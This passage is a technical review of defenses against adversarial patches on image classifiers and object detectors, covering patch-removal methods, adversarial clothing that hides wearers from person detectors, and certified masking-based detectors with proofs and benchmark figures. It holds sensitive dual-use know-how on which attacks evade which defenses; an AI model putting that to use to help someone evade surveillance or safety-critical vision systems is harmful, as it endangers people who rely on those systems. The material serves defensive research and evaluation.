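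The adaptive results are less reliable than the others. For five defenses, including Segment and Complete, Jedi and NutNet, Zheng and colleagues reused the adaptive attacks from the original papers, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that designers' own attacks are often too weak. The reused attack still defeated Segment and Complete, which had lost only about one point of AP in its designers' test. In that test, Liu and colleagues placed one patch at a random position in each image, whereas the benchmark put a patch on every person, which may explain part of the difference.

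Another weakness of PAD's good result is that Zheng and colleagues could not compute a gradient through Segment Anything, so they only constrained the patch to resemble its surroundings. They attribute PAD's robustness partly to this difficulty and DIFFender's to its randomness, but Athalye and colleagues overcame both obstacles when attacking other defenses. The case for Jedi and Zmask is better, because lowering a patch's entropy or the internal activity it causes also seems to weaken the attack. However, both gave poor protection even against attacks that ignored them.

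### Why natural-looking patches get through

When Zheng and colleagues attacked with T-SEA, which produces noise-like patches, NAPGuard raised average precision by 42.6 points and PAD raised it by 37.0. Against dog-like patches made with a diffusion model, the gains were only 2.8 points for NAPGuard, 13.4 for PAD and 0.2 for Segment and Complete.

A common explanation was that noise-like patches have more fine, high-frequency detail than their surroundings, whereas natural-looking ones blend in. Zheng and colleagues measured the frequency content of both kinds and found little difference in the high frequencies. They then compared the patches using Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how differently a standard image network represents two sets of images. The noise-like patches were close to one another, while the natural-looking ones were much farther apart. A model that has learned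 one noise-like patch can therefore recognize many others, but learning one natural-looking patch, such as a picture of a dog, helps it little with the rest. This fits part of the account in *NAPGuard* (2024), which attributes the difficulty of detecting natural-looking patches to both their variety and their resemblance to real objects.

One exception, a noise-like patch made for the YOLOv2 object detector, supports the same explanation because it was unusually far from the others and also evaded NAPGuard and Ad-YOLO. Retraining gives stronger evidence. When Zheng and colleagues trained three defenses on their more varied patches, AP under attack rose by 15 points on average. Segment and Complete improved from 4.2% to 71.3% against a type of patch missing from the new training set. Ad-YOLO rose only from 18.3% to 22.4% on the same patch, so more varied training data does not make every defense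 effective.

The natural-looking patches were also weak attacks. Without any defense, AP was 71% under the diffusion-made patches and 37% under T-SEA. With Segment and Complete, AP was still 71% under the diffusion-made patches and rose to 49% under T-SEA, so T-SEA's noisy patch remained the stronger attack even though the defense sometimes catches it. The gains against natural-looking patches are small partly because those patches did little damage in the first place.

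### Good masks and good protection

A defense that locates patches more accurately does not always protect better. In the benchmark, NAPGuard drew the most accurate masks by far, but NutNet, with only average masks, left the attacker with the lowest success rate. PAD and Segment and Complete show this even more clearly. Under T-SEA, their masks had nearly the same intersection over union with the true patches, 24% and 21%, but PAD raised AP by 37 points and Segment and Complete by 12.

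Intersection over union can be the same for a mask that is too small and one that is too large. If a patch has 1,000 pixels, a mask that covers 250 of them and nothing else scores 25%, and so does a mask that covers the whole patch and 3,000 pixels of background. The first mask leaves three quarters of the patch in place, while the second removes the whole patch along with some of the background. Zheng and colleagues found that Segment and Complete tends to draw masks that are too small, while PAD tends to draw masks that are too large.

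Oversized masks do damage that AP for people may not reflect. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues examined what these defenses erase besides the patch. Jing and Wang also led the work on PAD. The erased regions included faces and shop windows. The team counted an attacked image as damaged if the wrongly marked pixels exceeded 10% of the correctly marked ones. The table gives their results for a flower-shaped patch.

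| Defense | Patches found | Marked pixels outside the patches | Images damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete | 4.1% | 3.4% | 5.9% |
| Jedi | 5.2% | 80.1% | 14.6% |
| PAD | 55.2% | 61.5% | 87.5% |
| NutNet | 85.4% | 63.6% | 99.7% |
| SATED | 84.8% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

These numbers measure how much of the genuine image a defense destroys while removing an attack. They are not false alarm rates, because every image in this test contained a patch. Segment and Complete destroyed little of the genuine image mainly because it marked almost nothing.

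SATED, the study's own defense, prompts a multimodal language model to look for regions that don't belong in the scene and to reconsider any that are related to their surroundings. A segmentation model then outlines the remaining regions, and a diffusion model repaints them. Checking a region's meaning is a sensible way to avoid removing faces, and errors increased without that check. But the study covers adaptive attacks in only one sentence, which reports almost no effect and doesn't describe the attack. The missing description matters because the language model also processes the attacker's pixels.

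NutNet's results also differ between the two comparisons. It ranked first in the benchmark, but in *False Positives Matter* AP was often slightly lower with NutNet than with no defense. Neither study explains the difference. Block size is a plausible cause, because NutNet depends on blocks that are roughly the size of the patches.

PAD makes more errors on images other than the standard test photographs. In tests on high-resolution driving images reported in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), PAD often missed the patch or marked only a small part of it. It also mistook buildings behind pedestrians for patches. On one driving set, processing the images with PAD raised the attack's success rate from 38% to 51%. In the physical tests by Zheng and colleagues, which used 30 patch types and 540 frames from a phone camera, PAD found the patches but tended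 to mark the people as patches too. Several defenses that had scored lower on digital images did better than PAD in these tests.

### Patterns that cover a whole garment

These defenses assume that something recognizable remains once the patch is removed. Zheng and colleagues found that the defenses located larger patches more accurately but protected less well against them. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) extends the attack to clothing that covers people from the shoulders to the ankles.

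The first test used an ordinary square patch against Feature Norm Clipping, a defense that limits how strongly any location can activate the network. For a person whose box is three times as tall as it is wide, the standard patch covers about 13% of the box. At that size, the defense kept AP above 53% even under adaptive attack, compared with 37% without it. The defense no longer helped against an adaptive attack with a patch 1.5 times as wide, which covered about 30% of the box. Both patches had 300 × 300 adjustable pixels, so the larger one gave the attacker more area but no additional values to choose.

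To design the adversarial clothes, Zhang and colleagues optimized a texture on a 3D model of a person, seen from many angles against varied backgrounds. They shifted the texture slightly at each step because real clothes never sit exactly as they do on the 3D model. In simulation, seven of the nine defenses they tested failed against a texture optimized on the undefended object detector, with average precision (AP) at or below 5.3%. Feature Norm Clipping and an adversarially trained model (one trained on attacked images) held up better until the researchers adapted the attack to them.

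The researchers then optimized one texture jointly against the undefended model and those two. They printed it on fabric and had it made into a shirt and trousers. Two people wore the set while turning in a circle in front of a camera, and the attack succeeded in a frame if Faster R-CNN failed to detect the person.

| Defense | Frames in which the person went undetected |
|---|---|
| None | 96.1% |
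| Feature Norm Clipping | 98.4% |
| Segment and Complete | 96.1% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% |
| Adversarial Patch-Feature Energy | 94.5% |
| Jedi | 87.5% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | 82.8% |
| Universal Defensive Frame | 81.3% |
| Information Distribution Based Defense | 69.5% |
| Adversarial training | 64.8% |

The texture was optimized on only two of the nine defenses, so the attacker did not need to know which of the other seven was running. All four sets of clothes succeeded exactly as often against Segment and Complete and NAPGuard as against the undefended model, so these two defenses apparently removed nothing that affected the result. The clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera sees less of the pattern, but from the front they succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defense. Zhang and colleagues did not test PAD or NutNet.

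An adversarial pattern printed on a garment breaks several assumptions behind patch detection. Segment and Complete was trained on compact square patches and completes its mask to a square, which doesn't fit the shape of a pair of trousers. Methods that look for a region that stands out from its surroundings have little to compare, because the pattern ends where the person's clothes end. Each part of a larger pattern can also contribute less to the attack, so no single window has to look extreme.

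Even a perfect mask might not help, because blacking out a shirt and trousers leaves a head, two hands and a dark shape, from which the object detector must still infer a person. Zhang and colleagues tested simulated people in clothes with a random, harmless texture and found that AP was 88.5% without a defense but 48.5% with Segment and Complete, presumably because the defense erased much of the clothing. *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes a form of adversarial training, criticizes most existing defenses for addressing only patches, the simplest kind of physical attack.

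### The case for removing patches anyway

When the attacker doesn't adapt, these defenses prevent much more damage than they cause. In the benchmark, the three best raised mean AP from 31% to about 76%, and NAPGuard did so with almost no loss on clean images. The defenses can be placed in front of an existing object detector, but their running times vary widely. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video.

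These defenses also keep working to some degree when an attack exceeds what the designer expected. The size settings in Segment and Complete and NutNet are tuning choices, and neither defense requires the number of patches in advance. In the benchmark, PAD and NutNet kept AP above 80% with one to three patches in a scene, while the two certified defenses reached about 70% with one or two patches.

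How much these defenses help depends on the attacker. Someone who prints a published pattern has probably not optimized it against the defense. In the clothing study, the set optimized on the undefended model hid its wearer in 96% of frames with no defense, 28% with Local Gradient Smoothing and 25% with Information Distribution Based Defense. The set optimized on three models hid its wearer in 83% and 70% of frames against the same two defenses, and it would be just as easy to print once published.

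## Certified detection by masking every possible patch location

Defenses that find and remove a patch fail whenever they don't find it. A patch of limited size has a limited number of possible positions, so a defender can instead mask each position in turn. One of the masked images then contains none of the patch. The defender doesn't know which one, but can notice when the classifier labels the images differently.

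### The Minority Reports defense

McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, turned this idea into a detector with a proof. On MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits, it guards against patches of up to 5 × 5 pixels. The detector slides a 7 × 7 mask over the image one pixel at a time and classifies the image at each position, which gives a 22 × 22 grid of predictions. Because the mask is two pixels wider than the largest patch, it can cover the whole patch from a 3 × 3 block of positions, and the attacker cannot influence the predictions made there. If the classifier is accurate on masked images, all nine of these predictions give the true label.

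The detector then checks every 3 × 3 block of the grid. A block votes for a label if its nine predictions agree, and otherwise it abstains. If the votes name different labels, the detector raises an alarm. If they all name the same label, it returns that label. As long as the untouched cluster votes for the true label, the attacker cannot make the detector return a wrong one, because a vote for any other label triggers the alarm. On clean images, scattered mistakes only cause abstentions, because a false alarm requires all nine predictions in a block to agree on a wrong label.

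To certify a clean image, McCoyd and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the prediction whenever the square does not cover the whole patch. The image is safe if all 400 blocks vote for the same label. If one block abstains, the attacker might place the patch there and change all the other votes.

The published argument does not cover patches at the image border. For example, only one of the 484 positions hides a 5 × 5 patch in the corner, so every 3 × 3 cluster includes a position that leaves part of the patch visible. Letting the square extend two pixels beyond the edge would fix this.

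The published results use a softer voting rule, in which a block votes for a label if its average confidence in that label, excluding the lowest of the nine values, reaches a threshold. The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches. Images that raise an alarm count as errors in both measures.

| Images | High threshold | Middle threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
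| MNIST (digits) | 99.4% / 64.2% | 99.0% / 75.8% | 95.1% / 94.9% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 93.9% / 42.0% | 93.0% / 69.4% | 85.4% / 84.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 92.4% / 43.8% | 90.6% / 62.1% | 78.8% / 77.6% |

With a low threshold, the detector labels fewer images correctly without an alarm, but nearly all of those carry a certificate. The CIFAR-10 classifier alone labels 92.5% of images correctly, and most of the drop to 78.8% presumably comes from false alarms. The defense was almost useless when McCoyd and colleagues left out the training on partly hidden images.

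The certified defense by Chiang and colleagues had reached a clean accuracy of 47.8% and a certified accuracy of 30.3% on CIFAR-10 with the same patch size. The comparison overstates the advantage of Minority Reports, because their proof guarantees the correct label, whereas Minority Reports may raise an alarm instead.

Minority Reports is also slow because it needs 676 classifications for each 32 × 32 image. It would need 36,481 for an image 224 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch. McCoyd and colleagues proposed moving a larger square in bigger steps but tested only steps of one pixel.

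### Covering every position with a few masks

A proof needs only one prediction that the attacker cannot influence, not nine. The defender therefore needs only a covering mask set, which is a set of masks chosen so that, wherever a patch within the size bound is placed, at least one mask fully hides it. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives a recipe for building such a set that lets the defender choose the number of masks to suit the available compute.

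We first consider one axis, along which the image has width w, the patch has width p, and each mask has width m. The stride s is the distance between the starting points of neighboring masks. Masks start at pixels 0, s, 2s and so on, and a final mask starts at w − m so that it reaches the edge.

Suppose a patch starts at pixel a, and let i be the starting point of the last mask that starts at or before a. The next mask starts after a but no more than s pixels after i, so a is at most i + s − 1. The last pixel of the patch is then at most i + s + p − 2, and the last pixel of the mask is i + m − 1. The mask hides the whole patch if

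p ≤ m − s + 1

If no mask starts after i, the mask at i reaches the edge of the image, so the patch cannot extend past the mask. In two dimensions, the defender applies the same rule to rows and columns separately.

For k masks along each axis, Xiang and colleagues set the stride s to (w − p + 1)/k, rounded up, and the mask width to p + s − 1. With a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel patch (2% of the area) and six masks per axis, the stride is 193/6, rounded up to 33, and the masks are 64 pixels wide. They start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160 along each axis, which gives 36 masks in total. The condition holds exactly, because 64 − 33 + 1 = 32. If the patch is one pixel wider, it can fall where no single mask covers it completely. For example, a 33-pixel patch that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64, but the first mask ends at pixel 63 and the second starts at pixel 33.

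The same recipe gives the other rows of this table.

| Masks per axis | Stride | Mask width | Masks in total | Share of the image each mask hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 | 1 | 32 | 37,249 | 2% |
| 12 | 17 | 48 | 144 | 5% |
| 6 | 33 | 64 | 36 | 8% |
| 3 | 65 | 96 | 9 | 18% |
| 2 | 97 | 128 | 4 | 33% |

Using fewer masks makes the check faster, but each mask then hides more of the scene, and the model is more likely to mislabel what remains. Every set of masks in the table supports the same proof, so the defender can choose between them on speed and accuracy alone.

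Researchers still use this construction. *PatchCURE* (2023) uses it in a faster defense, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a classifier on images partly covered by pairs of the masks that the defense later applies.

### Why a harmful patch causes a disagreement

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest detector built on a covering mask set. The detector classifies the input and every masked copy of it, each made by overwriting one region of the input with fixed values. It raises an alarm if any copy gets a different label from the input. The certificate depends on one-mask agreement, meaning that the model gives every masked copy of an image the same label.

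Let f be the model and x a clean image with true label y. If f labels every masked copy of x as y, then any patch within the size bound that makes f mislabel x will raise an alarm.

To prove this, write the patched image as before:

x′ = (1 − P) ⊙ x + P ⊙ δ

Here P marks the attacker's region and δ is the content of the patch. The mask set is covering, so it includes a mask M that is 1 everywhere P is 1. Blacking out the pixels that M marks means multiplying by 1 − M, which is 0 throughout the patch. The term with δ disappears, and the factor 1 − P changes nothing because M already hides every pixel it would remove. This leaves

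(1 − M) ⊙ x′ = (1 − M) ⊙ x

The masked copies of the patched and clean images are identical, so f gives both the label y. If f gives the unmasked x′ any other label, the mismatch triggers the detector's alarm.

The proof requires only that f always gives the same image the same label. It holds for any δ, however the attacker found it. The attacker may know the model, the masks and the alarm rule, and may control the labels of the other 35 copies. Better gradients broke Local Gradient Smoothing, but they don't help against this defense because no change to the patch can affect the copy that hides it. The attacker could influence which pixels Digital Watermarking blacked out, but here the defender fixes the masks in advance.

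The hard part is getting the model to label every masked copy correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested the detector on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the 36 masks from the example and a transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. The table shows the results for the clean images.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 69.3% | 13.2% |
| Wrong label | 6.6% | 10.9% |

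The model labels 82.5% of the images correctly, counting those that raise an alarm. The 69.3% with a correct label and no alarm are exactly the correctly labeled images that carry a certificate. A correctly labeled image whose copies all get the true label has a certificate and raises no alarm. If any copy gets another label, the image has no certificate and raises a false alarm. For this detector, therefore,

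certified accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − false alarm rate)

With a false alarm rate of 16.0%, this gives 82.5% × 0.84 = 69.3%. A model that handles masked images better raises fewer false alarms and is certified on more images. In detectors that also use the model's confidence, the two may not improve together.

A single mislabeled masked copy can allow an attack to go undetected. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model correctly classifies a traffic sign as a speed limit of 50 km/h but labels some masked copies as 100. An attacker can place the patch in a region covered by one of those masks and design it so that the model also labels the full image and all the other copies as 100. Because all the labels then agree, the detector does not flag the attack.

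Zhou and colleagues' attack with 32-pixel patches evaded the detector on almost all the ImageNet images that lacked a certificate, so certification misses few ImageNet images that are actually safe. On German traffic signs, the attack succeeded on only a little over a quarter of the images without a certificate. The rest may be safe, or a stronger attack might succeed on them too.

### What silence means at run time

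The theorem starts from a clean image with a known label. A deployed detector receives only an input z, which may or may not contain a patch, and has no separate access to the clean scene x or its label. Xiang and colleagues say that their certificates estimate robustness across a test set and do not guarantee it for individual images in deployment.

Silence still proves something about the individual input. If the detector is silent, z has the same label as all its masked copies. Assuming that any patch is within the size bound, one of those copies hides it, and this copy is identical to the clean scene with the same mask applied. So

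f(z) = f((1 − M) ⊙ z) = f((1 − M) ⊙ x)

When an input raises no alarm, the returned label is the one the model would give the clean scene with the patched region hidden, so the attacker's pixels cannot force a different one. This holds whether or not the clean scene has a certificate.

But the label can still be wrong, because the model may misclassify the image when that region is hidden. Zhou and colleagues looked at images that were hard to certify even with a more permissive method and found two main kinds. Some show two objects from different classes, so hiding one makes the model predict the other's class. Others show a single object that looks like something else when partly masked.

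Such errors are partly due to the attacker. The model produces the wrong label, but the attacker chooses which region it has to do without, and can pick one it needs to classify the image correctly. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021), a detector that applies the same check inside a transformer, attributes these errors only to the model's limitations.

Huang and colleagues also show that if a clean scene raises no alarm, any patched version that raises no alarm must have the same label. Masking the patch location produces the same image from both versions, and each version has the same label as that masked image. An attacker can therefore change the label without raising an alarm only if the clean scene would have raised one.

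On ImageNet, an attacker can cause a wrong label without an alarm on at most 307 of 1,000 scenes. The other 693 are certified, so any patch that makes the label wrong raises an alarm. Of the 307, 241 raise an alarm even without a patch, and on most of these an attacker can probably find a patch that produces a wrong label and no alarm. On the remaining 66, the model is already wrong without a patch and the detector raises no alarm.

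Certified accuracy can mislead as a measure of how far to trust a prediction that passes the check, which is how Huang and colleagues suggest using it. It limits how many scenes an attacker can exploit, but the probability that a silent label is correct depends on how common attacks are. Without any attacks, 91.3% of the silent labels in this test were correct. If an attacker put a harmful patch in every scene, the 693 certified scenes would all raise alarms, and every silent label among the other 307 would be wrong.

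An input that raises no alarm also meets one-mask agreement for its own label, so it looks certified. If the label is correct, this agreement protects the input against a patch added later, but it cannot show whether the input already contains one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *MRCert* that masking-based detection gives no guarantee after deployment. This is true of the label's correctness, but the absence of an alarm still guarantees that the label matches the model's prediction for the clean scene with the patch location masked. *MRCert* obtains a stronger certificate for some patched inputs by requiring agreement across copies that each have several masks.

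### Wrong labels and changed labels

Researchers disagree about what certified detection should guarantee. Zhou and colleagues require an alarm whenever a patched image gets a wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y, and they read *Minority Reports* the same way. *PatchCensor* guarantees an alarm whenever the patch changes the image's label, f(x′) ≠ f(x). The defender certifies an image against wrong labels by checking that every masked copy gets the true label, and against changed labels by checking that every masked copy gets the same label as the clean image, right or wrong.

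The two guarantees are the same if the model labels the clean image correctly, because y and f(x) are then equal, but they differ if it doesn't. Suppose the model labels a cliff warning sign as an end-of-speed-limit sign, both in the full image and in all 36 copies. The image then has a certificate against changed labels, since a patch that produces any other label raises an alarm, even if the new label is correct. But it has no certificate against wrong labels, because the detector raises no alarm while the model gives the original wrong label, with or without a patch.

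Zhou and colleagues describe a more troubling version, in which the model misreads the clean sign but the masked copies disagree, so the detector raises an alarm. An attacker then adds a patch that keeps the wrong label and makes the copies agree with it. Because the label hasn't changed, a detector meant to catch only changes raises no alarm, and the car loses the warning it would have had without the patch. A system that acts on every label that comes without an alarm therefore needs the guarantee against wrong labels.

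The choice of definition affects claims about misclassified images but not published certified accuracy, which counts only correctly labeled images. In the ImageNet test, the 6.6% of images with a wrong label and no alarm would all qualify for a certificate against changed labels. Almost no misclassified image qualifies for a certificate against wrong labels. Among 8,751 misclassified ImageNet images, Zhou and colleagues found only one for which the model gave the true label to every masked copy.

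## Model designs that make the masking check cheaper and more accurate

Masking-based detection trades speed against accuracy on partly hidden images. *ScaleCert* reports that the 36,481 model runs in Minority Reports take about 49 seconds per image on a data-center graphics processor, even in parallel. A small covering mask set avoids that delay, but its masks are larger, so it can certify many images only if the model handles large masks well. In 2021 and 2022, several groups tried to ease this tradeoff by changing the model.

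### Masking features after a single run

*PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) runs the part of the network that requires the most computation only once. It uses BagNet-33, a convolutional network that describes an image with a grid of features, each computed from a square of 33 × 33 pixels called its receptive field. A patch alters only the features whose receptive fields overlap it. In most deep networks, features in the final layers have receptive fields that span much of the image, so a small patch can alter nearly all of these features.

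Suppose that the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field is r pixels wide, and neighboring fields start s pixels apart. A field overlaps the patch only if it starts within a particular stretch of p + r − 1 pixels. Along each axis, the patch can therefore alter at most

w = ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

features, where the brackets mean rounding up. In BagNet-33, s is 8, so a 32-pixel patch can alter at most 64/8 = 8 features in each direction. A 224-pixel image produces a grid of 24 × 24 features. The detector slides an 8 × 8 window over this grid, sets the features inside it to zero and computes a label from the others. The window has 289 positions, but each one repeats only the last and cheapest step of the classification. On CIFAR-10, Minority Reports takes about 100 times as much computation.

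PatchGuard++ also has a more lenient alarm rule. Let y₀ be the label from all the features, and let y_M and c_M be the label and the model's confidence in it when window M is zeroed. The detector raises an alarm if, for at least one window,

y_M ≠ y₀ and c_M > τ

where τ is a threshold that the defender chooses. Hiding part of an ordinary photograph often produces a wrong label with low confidence, and this rule avoids a false alarm in such cases. In return, the certificate becomes stricter, because every masked label must be correct and also have a confidence above τ. If the model gives the correct label with low confidence for one window, an attacker can place the patch there. The detector would then ignore the one label that the attacker cannot change.

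On ImageNet with 2% patches, a threshold of 0.8 gave a clean accuracy of 62.9% and a certified accuracy of 28.0%. Lowering it to 0.5 gave 60.9% and 39.0%, and lowering it to 0.3 gave 56.1% and 45.4%. Images that raise an alarm count as errors in these figures. At a threshold of zero, the rule becomes one-mask agreement and clean and certified accuracy are equal, so BagNet-33 could not certify more than about 56% of the images under either rule.

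The network is the main limit on the detector's ImageNet accuracy. BagNet-33 labels only 63% of ImageNet images correctly even without a detector, presumably because a 33-by-33-pixel square shows texture and small parts but rarely an object's shape. On ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the same detector reached 95.3% clean accuracy and 92.9% certified accuracy at a threshold of 0.5.

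### Keeping only the strongest early activity

ScaleCert, also from 2021, tries to reduce the number of runs using ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network with large receptive fields. Like SpaNN, it relies on the observation that patches tend to cause strong, concentrated activity in the early layers. ScaleCert adds up the activity across channels at each location in an early layer, keeps the 10% to 20% of locations with the highest totals, and sets the rest to zero. Pixels that feed only into the discarded locations can no longer affect the label, so the detector slides a mask over only the remaining pixels. It also merges mask positions that overlap heavily. In tests by Han and colleagues, this left 25 to 64 runs per image, which took 0.22 to 0.51 seconds.

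Han and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on pruned activity and partly hidden images, and they argue that pruning removes noise that would otherwise make the masked copies disagree. With 2% patches, ScaleCert had a clean accuracy of 58.5% and a certified accuracy of 55.4%. They compared this certified accuracy with 33.9% for PatchGuard++, which exaggerates the improvement, because PatchGuard++ certified 39.0% and 45.4% of images at the lower thresholds, with a clean accuracy close to ScaleCert's.

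Zhou and colleagues also question what ScaleCert's certificates prove. They describe its guarantee as "not deterministic" and write that the ScaleCert paper shows how the strategy could fail. Han and colleagues concede that their detector may not handle "rare examples that violate our assumption", but they don't specify the assumption.

ScaleCert's masks depend on the input, which is likely a weakness because the agreement theorem assumes masks fixed in advance. The patch influences which early locations are strongest, and therefore which masks the detector merges. The merged mask that hides the patch may be one that was not checked when certifying the clean image, and the model may give a wrong label with it. The published proof considers masks before merging, but the reported speeds depend on merging. The 55.4% is therefore better read as an estimate than as a proved lower bound.

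### Leaving out image tokens

A vision transformer cuts an image into square tiles, called tokens, and repeatedly combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention. PatchCensor, by Huang and colleagues, hides a region by blocking attention to its tokens. The transformer can then work with the remaining tokens, whereas a convolutional network has to process a black square as if it were part of the scene.

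The standard model in PatchCensor's tests divides a 224-pixel image into 14 × 14 tokens, each 16 pixels wide. A 32-pixel patch can overlap at most three tokens in each direction, so every mask removes a block of 3 × 3 tokens. This block can occupy 12 × 12 = 144 positions. By the covering condition, masks 48 pixels wide with a stride of 16 hide any patch up to 48 − 16 + 1 = 33 pixels wide. PatchCensor therefore needs more runs than ScaleCert, but its advantage is that the masked copies agree more often.

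Zhou and colleagues report that the main tables in the journal version of PatchCensor list different metrics under the same names, and that a later white paper corrects them. In the corrected tables, the pretrained transformer has 81.8% clean accuracy and 67.2% certified accuracy without any training for the defense. Fine-tuning on images with missing regions raises these to 82.7% and 69.4%. The white paper's summary table still pairs 81.8% with 69.4%, although the two figures come from different models. Clean accuracy here includes images that raise an alarm, unlike in PatchGuard++.

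Fine-tuning matters much more on German traffic signs. Without it, the transformer labeled 97.4% of the signs correctly but PatchCensor certified only 40.9%, so a model can evidently be very accurate on whole images and still depend on details that a small mask removes. Fine-tuning raised certified accuracy to 70.3% and hardly changed clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because a sign fills most of its image, so a mask usually covers part of the sign instead of the background.

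In *ViP* (2022), Li, Zhang and Xie kept PatchCensor's masks but changed how the transformer was trained. One of their models, DeiT, had a clean accuracy of 81.9%, nearly the same as PatchCensor's transformer, but its certified accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 67.2% for PatchCensor's. They attribute the difference to stronger data augmentation (altering the training images in many ways).

Their best model came from masked-autoencoder pretraining, in which the model learns to reconstruct images with most of their tokens missing before it learns to classify. Losing nine of 196 tokens is a small disturbance by comparison. Without any training specifically for patch detection, this model reached a clean accuracy of 83.7% and a certified accuracy of 74.6%. The benefit was larger when more of the image was missing. Against patches covering a quarter of the image, certified accuracy was 37.1% for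 PatchCensor's transformer without fine-tuning, 48.4% for DeiT and 53.4% for the masked autoencoder.

### The price of each check

The masked autoencoder is accurate enough on partly hidden images that the defender can use larger masks to save time. Li and colleagues tried full-height vertical bands. For 2% patches, a band three tokens wide has 12 possible positions, compared with 144 for a square block. The band hides 21% of the image instead of 5%, but certified accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 70.6%. In their speed test, which used patches up to 17 pixels wide, bands cut the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds.

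The time masking takes grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of masks. In timings by Zhou and colleagues, classifying an image once took 4 milliseconds, and each masked copy added about 4 more. A set of 36 masks took 155 milliseconds, nine masks took 39 and four took 20. A camera that records 30 frames per second leaves 33 milliseconds for each frame, so on that hardware only the four-mask set would be fast enough. The detector can stop early when it finds a disagreement, but it must classify every masked copy before it can pass an image without an alert. Most images contain no patch, so the check usually takes the full time.

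A smaller model can speed up the check without weakening the certificates. When Huang and colleagues compared three sizes of transformer on 1,000 ImageNet images, the smallest, with 22 million parameters, was the fastest and had the highest certified accuracy. They suspect the larger models had overfitted. Larger tokens also save time, because there are fewer of them to process and fewer mask positions to try. But the maximum patch size the masks cover then rises in larger steps. To guard against a 47-pixel patch with 32-pixel tokens, the defender needs masks designed for patches of up to 64 pixels, which lowers certified accuracy.

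Huang and colleagues also suggest running the check only on critical frames and using faster methods on the rest. That would make certified detection fast enough to run in real time, but the guarantee would cover only the frames the system selects, and an attacker might be able to influence the selection.

### How much came from the models

The table compares the designs on ImageNet with 2% patches. The runs are in addition to the one on the unmasked image.

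| Design | What the detector hides | Masked runs | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, threshold 0.5 | 8 × 8 features | None | 60.9% (alarms count as errors) | 39.0% |
| ScaleCert | Pixels that feed the strongest early activity | 25 to 64 | 58.5% (alarms apparently count as errors) | 55.4% (guarantee disputed) |
| PatchCensor, not fine-tuned | 3 × 3 tokens | 144 | 81.8% | 67.2% |
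| PatchCensor, fine-tuned | 3 × 3 tokens | 144 | 82.7% | 69.4% |
| ViP, square masks | 3 × 3 tokens | 144 | 83.7% | 74.6% |
| ViP, bands | 3 columns of tokens | 12 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

The clean accuracies in the table make the progress look greater than it is. If alarms counted as errors for ViP too, its clean accuracy with square masks would be 74.6%, the same as its certified accuracy. That is still well above the 60.9% for PatchGuard++.

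Most of the rise in certified accuracy came from base models that cope better with missing regions. Huang and colleagues applied their mask positions and the plain agreement rule to a ResNet-50 without fine-tuning. The ResNet-50 labeled 80.6% of the images correctly, almost as many as the transformer, but its certified accuracy was only 56.0%, compared with the transformer's 67.2%. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference when they tested every model with the same 36 black squares. Certified accuracy was 55.9% for a ResNet-50, 64.9% for a standard vision transformer and 69.3% for a masked autoencoder, although their clean accuracies differed by only about two points.

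Leaving out tokens instead of covering pixels with black squares probably helps too, but less. PatchCensor's 67.2% is 2.3 points above the result for a standard transformer with black squares, and ViP's 74.6% is 5.3 points above the result for a masked autoencoder with black squares. Part of that gain must come from other differences, such as mask size, because the black squares were 64 pixels wide and the token masks only 48.

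ScaleCert's pruning is harder to credit with a large gain. ScaleCert's certified accuracy is slightly below that of the ordinary ResNet-50 in the PatchCensor tests, but that ResNet-50 was better trained. ScaleCert also certified a larger share of the images that its own model labeled correctly, roughly 75% compared with 69% for the ResNet-50. Pruning may have contributed to the larger share, but so may the fine-tuning on partly hidden images.

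Changing the model raised certified accuracy more than changing the alarm rule did. When Zhou and colleagues moved the PatchGuard++ rule from BagNet-33 to a masked autoencoder, certified accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 39.0% to 61.4%. However, their version masked pixels instead of features, so it lost the speed PatchGuard++ gained from running the model only once. Replacing the rule with plain agreement added another 7.9 points but raised the false alarm rate from 5.6% to 16.0%.

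## Confidence thresholds and the cost of false alarms

The trivial detector, which raises an alarm on every image, is certified on all of them but never passes an image for the system to use. With the masked autoencoder that Zhou and colleagues tested on ImageNet, its certified accuracy would be 82.5%, compared with 69.3% for one-mask agreement. A new detector can close this gap by handling masked images better or by raising more alarms, and you can't tell which from certified accuracy.

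HiCert, a detector that Zhou and colleagues proposed in December 2025, has the highest certified accuracy in their tests. Adjusting a single threshold changes it from one-mask agreement to the trivial detector.

### Low confidence as a reason for an alarm

One-mask agreement is weak when the model mislabels masked copies. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the model is usually unsure about these copies, and HiCert uses that uncertainty as evidence.

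Let z be the input, z_M its copy under mask M, and c(z_M) the model's confidence in the label it gives that copy. HiCert raises an alarm if, for at least one mask,

f(z_M) ≠ f(z) or c(z_M) < τ

A clean image x with true label y gets a certificate if, for every mask,

f(x_M) = y or c(x_M) < τ

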